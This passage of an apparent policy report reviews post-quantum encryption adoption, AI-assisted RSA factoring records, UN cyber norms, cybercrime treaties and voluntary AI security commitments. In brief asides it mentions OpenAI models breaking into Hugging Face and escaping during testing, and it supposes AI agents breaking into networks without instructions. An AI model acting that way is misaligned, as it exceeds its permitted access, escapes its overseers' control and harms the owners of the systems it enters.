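Governments have set dates for the same transition, but so far those dates do not predict which countries' websites have moved. The study sampled 10,000 leading domains under each country's ending, such as .au for Australia.

| Country | Target year when the study was done | Domains using the new method, March 2026 |
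|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2030 | 53% |
| France | 2030 | 27% |
| Germany | 2030 | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 2035 | 45% |
| India | 2035 | 40% |
| United States | 2035 | 57% |

Places with targets of 2030 or 2031 had reached 32.4% adoption on average, compared with 45.7% for those with later targets. Hosting explains most of the difference. Among domains hosted by Cloudflare, adoption was 93.5% in places with earlier targets and 94.1% in those with later ones. Among owner-managed domains, the figures were 9.6% and 8.4%. Adoption also did not follow the priorities in national plans. It was 38% for government sites and about 68% for online shops, and in Canada, Germany and India fewer than 7% of government domains had adopted the upgrade.

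This is weak evidence that deadlines fail, because a 2030 deadline does not require anyone to finish by March 2026, and eight sets of policies are too few for much of a comparison. The figures do show that early progress on the web came from something other than deadlines.

A scan of public websites also misses many of the systems governments care about most, including private company networks, classified systems and virtual private networks. This scan did not test email or messaging either. When a content delivery network handles a visitor's connection, the scan tests that connection but not the one between the delivery network and the owner's server. Progress inside organizations could be better than on the public web, but the low figure for owner-managed sites makes that seem unlikely.

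US deadlines have since moved closer. In September 2022, the US National Security Agency announced quantum-resistant requirements for systems that hold classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work (NSA, 2022). New purchases for those systems must comply from January 1, 2027. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an executive order of June 22, 2026, set deadlines of the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for signatures in the most valuable and sensitive of the other federal systems. The order also called for a proposed rule requiring certain contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

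Google has set 2029 as its target for moving its own systems to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain wants large organizations to have a plan for the move by 2028 and to finish it by 2035 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

### The long life of old keys

Old RSA keys show how long the slowest part of a transition can last. RSA, invented in 1977, uses a public number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number into those primes can decrypt messages or forge signatures. Key length is the size of the public number in bits.

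By 2010 cryptographers had recommended phasing out 1024-bit keys within three to four years. NIST's rules barred US agencies from creating new signatures with them after 2013, and the public certificate industry moved to 2048 bits at about the same time. But the IETF's 2018 rules for signing email still allow 1024-bit keys while recommending 2048. Old devices are harder to upgrade because their keys may be fixed in hardware or in software that nobody updates.

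For years the public record for factoring stayed well below 1024 bits. In 2020 a French and American team factored an 829-bit number using the equivalent of 2,700 years of computing on one processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number using the best known method, the general number field sieve, and existing open-source software. AI coding agents helped move the slowest steps onto graphics chips and tune them, which made the most expensive step about ten times cheaper. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the total at about 4,900 days of work by one chip, spread across many chips over two weeks, at a cost of roughly $414,000.

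Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from the company's Claude model and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026).

A standard formula gives a rough idea of what these records mean for longer keys. For a number *N*, the work required by the number field sieve grows approximately as

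exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit key takes nearly 80 times as much work to break as an 862-bit one. At Lu's costs, that is about $32 million, or about six months on 2,048 chips. The formula leaves out memory limits and other practical problems, so the true cost could be several times higher, though further tuning could lower it. Either way, a government or a large technology company could afford to break a valuable 1024-bit key. A 2048-bit key would take about 90 billion times as much work as Lu's number, or more than a million years on a million chips of the same kind.

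Researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria have also made the remaining old keys less safe by finding a shortcut against "textbook" RSA, which processes numbers without the usual protective padding. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reported that the shortcut cuts the work for a 1024-bit key from 2^80 operations to 2^65, a factor of about 33,000. The attacker first has to make the target device process billions of chosen numbers, which a well-monitored online service would probably notice. But smart cards, security tokens and the specialized hardware that companies use to guard keys can also perform textbook RSA, and some of that equipment gets little monitoring.

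In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with researchers from the same two institutions, found a cheaper way to attack many 1024-bit keys together. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), each additional key costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier techniques. This matters for old equipment because an attacker no longer needs a single key valuable enough to justify the full cost.

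The official retirement of 1024-bit keys came more than twelve years before these attacks, early enough that the new records don't threaten organizations that followed it. Those still using the old keys were relying on the high cost of an attack, which AI-assisted engineering has quickly reduced.

### Defaults and mandates

The web figures support the view that a default chosen by a few large companies spreads faster than a government mandate. When Cloudflare changes a setting, thousands of sites change with it, and their owners need no budget, training or persuasion. This pattern is much weaker outside public websites.

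Relying on a few companies has its own risks. A faulty file at Cloudflare made many websites unreachable for hours on November 18, 2025. Websites that share a security method can also share its weaknesses, not just its protection. Every domain in the study that used a quantum-resistant method by default used the same hybrid, with the same version of ML-KEM.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company reported no practical break, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, according to Otto. If ML-KEM failed, X25519, the older half of the hybrid, would still protect traffic against ordinary computers, but not against a quantum computer, which could break X25519 too.

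Cryptographers quoted in Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* advised organizations to keep migrating. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego said that stopping would leave them with older methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break. If a new method needed repair, the few companies that spread it quickly could probably replace it quickly too.

Mandates have also worked, especially when the authority issuing them controlled the systems concerned, as with ARPANET's forced switch to TCP/IP in 1983. The federal HTTPS requirement applied to the government's own websites, and the technology was already mature. China rapidly adopted signed routing records through its national registry, an approach that seems to combine a mandate with a default.

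Mandates are much less effective when the technology is impractical. In the 1980s, European authorities and large computer makers backed OSI, a rival to TCP/IP that international committees had designed in great detail. Bucknall and colleagues describe how its complexity made it hard to build products that worked together. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were using email over TCP/IP to coordinate their work on OSI. The US and European mandates faded, and OSI as a whole disappeared.

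Defaults also don't reach systems that no provider can change remotely. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to list the encryption they use, plan replacements and make sure new equipment can switch methods. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reported that the agency was particularly concerned about the keys that devices use to check their own built-in software. These keys may be impossible to change after purchase.

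Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) argued that few people had moved to quantum-resistant encryption until the danger seemed immediate. That fairly describes most systems that owners run themselves, but nearly half of the websites in the study had already moved by March. A purchasing rule is probably the stronger tool for equipment with fixed keys, but it works slowly. The NSA gave more than four years' notice of its January 2027 rule, and vulnerable devices bought before then could stay in use for many years.

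## 1998 to 2026: United Nations norms for state conduct in cyberspace

Companies cannot stop governments from breaking into one another's networks by changing a default setting, so diplomats have tried to restrain governments through agreements. The effort began in 1998, when Russia introduced a resolution on information technology and international security in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it without a vote that December. The resolution did little more than invite states to submit their views.

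### Eleven voluntary norms

Small groups of government experts did most of the UN's work on these norms over the next two decades. They came from 15 countries at first and later from 25, according to CircleID's *UN Cyber Diplomacy II*. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six such groups from 2004. The first ended without a report. In 2013 the third agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. The fourth wrote eleven voluntary norms in 2015, seventeen years after Russia's resolution, and on 23 December the General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by them.

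Several of the norms concern cooperation, such as answering another state's request for help during an attack. Three others matter most for AI.

The best-known norm protects critical infrastructure, the systems behind services such as power, water and hospitals. A state should not carry out or knowingly support an operation that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages such systems or impairs their service to the public. The requirements of intent and of a breach of international law both leave gaps. If a government sent an AI agent after one target and the agent shut down a hospital's network by mistake, the government could say it never intended the damage. EU Cyber Direct argues more broadly that AI brings forms of autonomy that strain norms written for operations directed by humans.

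Under the second norm, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with computers. The experts explained in 2021 that a government should take reasonable steps once it knows of such an act, but need not monitor everything on its networks. The norm could apply when attackers rent computing power in another country to run their models. But because the duty depends on knowledge, a host government that cannot detect the misuse has little obligation to stop it. A government could also argue that the norm does not cover criminals, or an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network without instructions, because in law only states commit internationally wrongful acts.

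Governments also disagree about this norm's legal force. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that the norm restates a duty of due diligence that already binds every state. At the UN in July 2026, Malawi's delegate called the norm voluntary, as the experts had.

Third, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share the available remedies. AI models have made this norm more pressing by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. The norm does not specify who should receive a report first. Since September 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, which may give the state's hackers early notice. The norm also does not clearly oblige an intelligence agency to disclose the flaws it finds itself.

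### Failure in 2017, consensus in 2021

The next group of experts ended its work in June 2017 without a report because its members could not agree on how international law applies in cyberspace. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm that a state may retaliate lawfully against a cyber operation, defend itself against an armed attack, and rely on the laws of war. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations.

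In 2018 the General Assembly responded by setting up two bodies. The United States sponsored another expert group, and Russia sponsored an "open-ended working group" in which all 193 member states could take part. Both reached consensus in 2021. The experts went into more detail, but the working group's report gave the norms wider backing, because any of those states could have objected. A second working group began in 2021 and ran until July 2025.

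### A new treaty or the old norms first

States agreed on the eleven norms but still disagree about whether they are enough. Russia and China want new norms and a binding treaty. Most Western governments want states to implement the existing norms first and then look for gaps.

Both camps put resolutions to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with international security, in late 2023. CircleID's *UN and Cybersecurity* gives the votes.

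| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: a Programme of Action to review how states carry out the norms | 158 | 10, including Russia and China | 12 |
| Russia: the future of the working group | 112 | 52, including the United States, Japan and all EU members | 11 |

The votes in favor add up to 270, and the UN has 193 members, so at least 77 countries voted for both. The dispute seems to have had two committed camps and a large group between them that saw no need to choose.

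Russia's side has a fair point that voluntary norms create no legal liability. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian association's account of the talks, argues that binding duties could also protect supply chains and curb the spread of malicious software. But a treaty would not by itself establish who was behind an attack. CircleID's *Five Things* says that states have no agreed method for identifying attackers, and that those with the best evidence are reluctant to share it. An accused government could therefore deny breaking a treaty as easily as it now denies breaking a norm.

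### The Global Mechanism

On 11 July 2025 the second working group agreed by consensus to replace itself with a permanent body. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, called this a major outcome of four years' effort. The compromise left open whether states would negotiate a treaty, and by October the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) was saying it wanted the new body to discuss legally binding agreements.

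This body, the Global Mechanism, works in five-year cycles. Its members hold a plenary meeting in each of the first four years, along with meetings of two thematic groups. One group covers specific security problems, and the other covers building countries' technical and legal capacity. In the fifth year, members review how the body works. Unlike earlier groups, it does not lapse by default. Every decision needs consensus, so any member can block one. EU Cyber Direct expects a permanent body to end the recurring disputes over what should come next. It also warns that diplomats will lose the deadline pressure that produced most of the earlier agreements.

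The first meeting, on 30 and 31 March 2026, dealt with organization. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that within minutes Russia disputed how the UN secretariat had handled the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador. The first full plenary followed from 20 to 24 July, with 324 statements. Members agreed on agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries, and the people running the thematic groups began work.

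Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that states blocked 50 of the 92 nongovernmental organizations that applied to take part, and that Russia alone objected to 43. The blocked organizations included universities and security companies. A single state's objection is enough to block an applicant, and the state need not give a reason. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow considered some applicants politically biased, and that European countries had also rejected some Russian organizations.

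The treaty dispute returned to the First Committee in October. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reported that Russia submitted a draft resolution favoring a binding treaty centered on national sovereignty. Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the Mechanism from outside because it could not do so from within. Russia called its wording neutral. After nine months, the Mechanism had a timetable and plans for an online portal on training and cooperation, with money pledged by India, but no new commitment about how states should behave.

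### AI on the agenda

The Mechanism's agenda follows the five parts of the existing framework: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures, and capacity-building. It has no separate item for AI, but many delegates raised AI in July when they discussed threats, as the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) shows.

France's delegate said that AI had not yet fundamentally changed the nature of attacks but had made them faster and easier to scale. The delegate was more worried about a new divide between countries with access to frontier models, or the means to assess them, and everyone else. According to Kommersant, China's representative criticized Western countries for discussing the cyber abilities of the most advanced models within a small group and wanted all interested states involved. The Bulgarian newspaper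 24 Chasa reported that China also submitted a position paper in which it asserted each country's right to choose its own AI technology.

Others wanted to limit the subject. New Zealand asked the Mechanism to focus on what AI means for cybersecurity and leave wider AI governance to other UN processes. In October the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to debate "superintelligence" in the military domain. *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, lists ransomware, critical infrastructure and AI's effect on cybersecurity among the subjects on which the EU wants practical work.

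That work would fall to the thematic groups, which are due to first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. The groups are informal and cannot make decisions, so any agreed language on AI would have to wait for a plenary, in 2027 at the earliest. López may be able to connect the Mechanism with the UN's separate dialogue on AI governance, which she also co-chairs.

### What states have done with the norms

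Most evidence on implementation comes from governments describing their own work. In 2021 the first working group invited them to complete a voluntary survey on the norms, hosted by the UN's disarmament research institute. In July 2026 the EU circulated examples of its efforts. Such reports can show that a country has a response team or a policy for reporting flaws, but a government is unlikely to use one to admit that it broke a norm, for example by attacking a power grid.

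The contact directory is easier to check. States agreed in May 2024 to list officials whom other governments could reach during a cyberattack, much as Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. European countries had already tried the idea through their regional security organization, the OSCE. Zimbabwe's delegate called the directory one of the working group's most practical achievements. But according to EU Cyber Direct, making it a working tool for crises is still a task for the Mechanism's first years.

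Consequences for cyberattacks can take years, as two attacks on Ukraine's power grid show. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for several hours. A year later they caused another blackout, this time in Kyiv. In July 2020, more than four and a half years after the first blackout, the EU imposed sanctions on the Russian military intelligence unit that it held responsible. That October, US prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers, who remained out of reach in Russia. The sanctions did not end Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid.

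A newer case tested the directory. On 13 July 2026 France said that Russia's security service, the FSB, had been attacking it for more than ten years. Germany described related operations against several EU countries and Ukraine, and said some could have caused catastrophic damage to electricity networks or dams. The EU and Britain imposed sanctions on nine people and four organizations that month. At the plenary a week later, Russia called the accusations fabricated and said its accusers had never used the directory. France replied that it had exhausted the appropriate channels, and Germany said it had complained directly to Moscow. Neither said it had used the directory. Nobody at the UN had the authority to decide who was right.

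Cooperation has worked better when the victim had willing partners. In June 2025 ransomware locked Tonga's national health records, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. Partners helped restore the system, and in 2026 Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly blamed an affiliate of a known criminal group.

### Slow norms or failed ones

CircleID's *Five Things* argues that decades of consensus documents have not meaningfully changed how states behave. Its main example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. The compounds are in known locations, and some local authorities protect them. If states will not apply the territory norm to these compounds, they are unlikely to apply it to a hidden server.

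The political scientist Joseph Nye answered this kind of criticism in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (2022) by observing that states took about two decades after the first atomic bombs to reach their first agreements on nuclear weapons. Cyber diplomacy was at about the same point, counting from the late 1990s, when the internet became important to whole economies. In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), Martha Finnemore, who helped devise the life-cycle account of norms, and the lawyer Duncan Hollis treat a norm as a continuing process in which governments and others persuade, reward and teach one another. On this view, an agreed text is one step, and its first violations do not show that the process has failed.

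These replies explain why a lack of results after eleven years need not mean failure. They are also hard to disprove, since a failing norm can look like a slow one for a long time. Nye's comparison is weak too, because governments could check the 1963 test ban by detecting atmospheric nuclear tests from abroad, whereas cyberattacks are much easier to deny.

Finnemore and Sikkink's test of whether governments feel obliged to explain themselves is more useful here, and in July 2026 governments did explain themselves. Iran complained of more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its infrastructure during the February war, and Israel accused Iran of attacking hospitals. Russia denied the charges against it and cited a UN resolution requiring accusers to substantiate them. None of the three defended attacks on civilian services as legitimate. Governments therefore use the norm on critical infrastructure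 to blame each other, but there is little sign yet that it prevents attacks.

### Two treaties on cybercrime

Criminal law has moved further toward binding rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in November 2001. Countries that join must outlaw offences such as breaking into computers, and must help one another obtain electronic evidence. The convention needed only five ratifications to come into force, which it did in July 2004. By 2025 it had about 80 parties, including the United States but not Russia, China or India.

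Western governments preferred to expand that treaty, but many developing countries objected that they had played no part in writing it and wanted one negotiated at the UN. The UN negotiations produced the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. Governments began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. It covers attacks on computers as well as crimes such as online fraud and the grooming of children. Its members can ask one another to preserve data before it disappears, and each must keep a contact point open around the clock.

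By 6 November 2026, 95 states had signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime and three had ratified it, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). Qatar ratified it in February, and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. The treaty comes into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification. The Budapest Convention had only two ratifications after its first year, so this start is not unusually slow. But the new treaty needs more ratifications than the Budapest Convention did, so it will probably take longer to come into force.

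| | UN norms | Budapest Convention | UN cybercrime convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem known | 1998: Russia's resolution | 1989: Council of Europe recommendation on computer crime | Long known; UN talks approved in 2019 |
| Text agreed | 2015 | November 2001 | December 2024 |
| In force | Not applicable: voluntary | July 2004 | Not yet: 3 of 40 ratifications |
| Carried out | Mostly self-reported | About 80 parties by 2025 | Too early |
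| Effect measured | No agreed measure | No agreed measure | Too early |

Even a binding treaty can place different obligations on different states. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the Dutch government's record of the UN convention against cybercrime, lists the conditions that the first three members attached. Qatar rejected three articles on sexual offences. Azerbaijan will punish damage to data only if it causes serious harm, and illegal access only if someone gets past security measures with the intent to obtain data or another dishonest intent. All three refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes over the treaty.

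Both conventions define illegal access as an intentional offence, which also limits what they can do about AI. A person who uses a model to break into a hospital's network commits the same crime as one who does it by hand. But if an AI agent breaks in without instructions to do so, prosecutors may find nobody who intended the access.

Some governments already want to add to the UN cybercrime convention. China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI, and Russia has proposed a much longer list of offenses that includes criminal uses of AI (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Critics had warned that the original text was vague enough for authoritarian governments to use it to justify censorship and surveillance. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp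 (2026) sees a UN meeting on a possible protocol, planned for January, as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. China's AI proposal concerns what people publish, so it would do little about AI agents that break into networks.

### When export controls hampered defenders

Governments have also tried to restrict the tools used in cyberattacks. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its 41 members added controls related to "intrusion software", partly because European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

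The controls defined intrusion software as code that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and then takes data or makes a program run commands from an outside source. They covered systems specially designed to create, deliver or operate this software, and the technology, including technical know-how, needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

Defenders rely on much of the same knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an attack to prove that it is real, then explains it to a software maker in another country. Under a strict reading of the controls, that explanation could require an export licence, and the flaw would stay unfixed while officials considered the application. Because of the legal complications, Hewlett-Packard withdrew in 2015 from a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate new flaws so that companies can fix them. The US Commerce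 Department proposed its own version of the controls that May, but dropped it after receiving hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and went back to negotiate.

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. They also narrowed the controls on software used to operate intrusion tools, so that they covered only software that commands or controls those tools. The United States put the revised controls into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed to control intrusion software in 2013. Controls on AI models that find and exploit flaws would also be hard to write without restricting defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

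France and Britain have since tried to restrain the market in hacking tools through a voluntary initiative, the Pall Mall Process. Participating states adopted a code of practice for governments in April 2025, and in July 2026 the two countries opened negotiations on guidelines for the companies that sell the tools.

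## 2023 to early 2026: the first international commitments on AI security

UN diplomats took seventeen years to get from a first resolution on cybersecurity to eleven norms for states. With AI, governments approached developers first. The White House obtained written commitments from seven companies less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments and companies agreed on four more texts over the next ten months. None of the five texts is legally binding.

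### Five texts in ten months

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, two of them on security. According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, they agreed to treat unreleased model weights as "core intellectual property" and to limit access to people whose jobs required it. They also agreed to run programs to detect insider threats, such as an employee who copies the weights for a competitor, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws.

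In a separate commitment on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what can go wrong, the companies agreed to look at whether a model could help people find and exploit software flaws, could control physical systems or could copy itself. The eight commitments therefore touched on all three kinds of AI security risk, including unauthorized action by an AI system, three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

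The commitments also had large gaps. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that they covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier, which left out every model already on sale, such as GPT-4. The promise to protect "unreleased" weights did not apply to developers that publish their weights, as Meta did. The Associated Press pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (PBS, 2023) that the text named no one to audit the companies or hold them to account.

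The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published its code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, after the talks known as the Hiroshima process. Under the sixth of its eleven points, developers should maintain physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders throughout a system's life. Companies did not sign the code, unlike the White House text, but since 2025 they have been able to report voluntarily on how they follow it.

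Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration. It named cybersecurity as an area where the most capable models were especially worrying, and its signatories agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies. It gave no advice on how to secure a model. The United States and China both signed it, and China's government joined none of the other four texts.

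The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* were more useful to engineers. The British and US cybersecurity agencies published them that November with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines cover an AI system's design, development, deployment and operation. They advise developers to work out who might attack a system before building it, check software and data from suppliers, control access to the model's weights and prepare for incidents. They also advise making the safest settings the default, which is how the newest web encryption spread so quickly. The agencies could not require anyone to follow this advice.

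Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. The commitments repeated the White House promise on weights almost word for word and added a deadline and a stopping rule. Each company would publish a safety framework setting out which level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. The law firm Freshfields noted that these thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the companies' promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

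### More signatures, fewer commitments

The French government devoted much of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to investment and wider access to AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In a speech at the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

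India's summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from hazards toward spreading AI's benefits, a shift that *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes as decisive. Only one of the closing declaration's seven themes dealt with secure and trusted AI. The United States and China both signed. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the text contained no concrete commitments and that 86 countries and two international organizations had signed it when it was announced. Within days the total had risen to 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

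Companies at the summit made two new voluntary commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the summit's other tangible result. One concerned data on how people use AI and the other concerned testing models in more languages, so neither addressed security.

The number of states that signed the New Delhi Declaration is little evidence of whether a norm on AI security is spreading. Nearly half the world's states signed, including the two that matter most for frontier AI, so the declaration did very well by Finnemore and Sikkink's two rules for a tipping point. But those rules assume that states are accepting a particular standard of conduct, and a government could sign the declaration without changing anything it did.

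### The network of institutes

The summits also produced a network of government bodies that test AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the Bletchley meeting, and others followed. At Seoul, governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. The network's first meeting covered AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models and risk assessment.

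Several members soon moved away from the word "safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on long-term priorities. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) emphasises the removal of "safety" in its headline.

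The new name narrowed the network's stated purpose but perhaps not its usefulness, since countries cannot easily recognize each other's safety tests until their testers agree on how to run them. Members have since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. But the network can only advise, and cannot make a company submit a model for testing or delay a release.

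### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding international treaty on AI deals mainly with human rights. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, after two years of negotiation among its 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, governments must, among other duties, make sure that AI does not undermine democratic institutions and set requirements for transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content. They must also assess AI's risks to human rights and offer remedies to people it harms. The treaty's article on reliability mentions computer security as something that governments could require.

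The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters for AI security. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defense at all. A government that used AI to break into another country's networks would almost certainly invoke one of these exemptions. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers test their most capable models before release, so this exemption could cover the stage at which OpenAI's models escaped.

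Each government can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU said it would apply the convention to companies through its own AI Act, so ratification gives European companies few new duties.

The convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. According to the Council of Europe, the convention will enter into force just over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three, but fifteen member states have signed and could ratify. After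 two years, the AI convention has fewer ratifications than the Budapest Convention on cybercrime had after one. A Council of Europe leaflet nevertheless describes a global framework as in place and implementation as the next step.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

The most detailed study of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied these questions to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company received a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

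The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, at 13%. Some scores are inflated because companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images.

Protecting model weights had the lowest score of the eight commitments. It was scored on three questions, about secure storage, insider threats and limits on access. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is given zero in one place and full marks in another. On either count, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each satisfied two of the three questions.

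The Seoul promises were easier to check because they had a deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, though xAI's was only a draft. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had missed at least one part of the promise. By May, twelve companies had published a framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had not published one in November 2025.

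*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The scores are low partly because the researchers compared a new industry with very old ones. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so a company at the median could have tripled its score using promises that competitors had already made.

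Scores varied more for security measures than for any other way of reducing risk. Five companies have a reported security score in both studies.

| Company | Public evidence of protecting weights, end of 2024 | Security measures described in its framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 67% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 67% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 40% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

The columns measure different things, so Amazon's higher figure does not show that its security improved. Its framework has nearly three pages on security infrastructure, including the encryption standards the company uses. xAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored zero in the second study. xAI wrote only that it had appropriate security standards in place.

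Some frameworks set demanding security goals without explaining how to meet them. Meta scored 75% for defining how closely it would guard models at each level of danger, but 10% for describing the safeguards. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having outsiders verify their security, and each scored 25% for it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, published a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic had the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so the grades partly measure agreement with the institute's own cause. The institute left out weight theft because companies rarely disclose how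 they protect their model weights.

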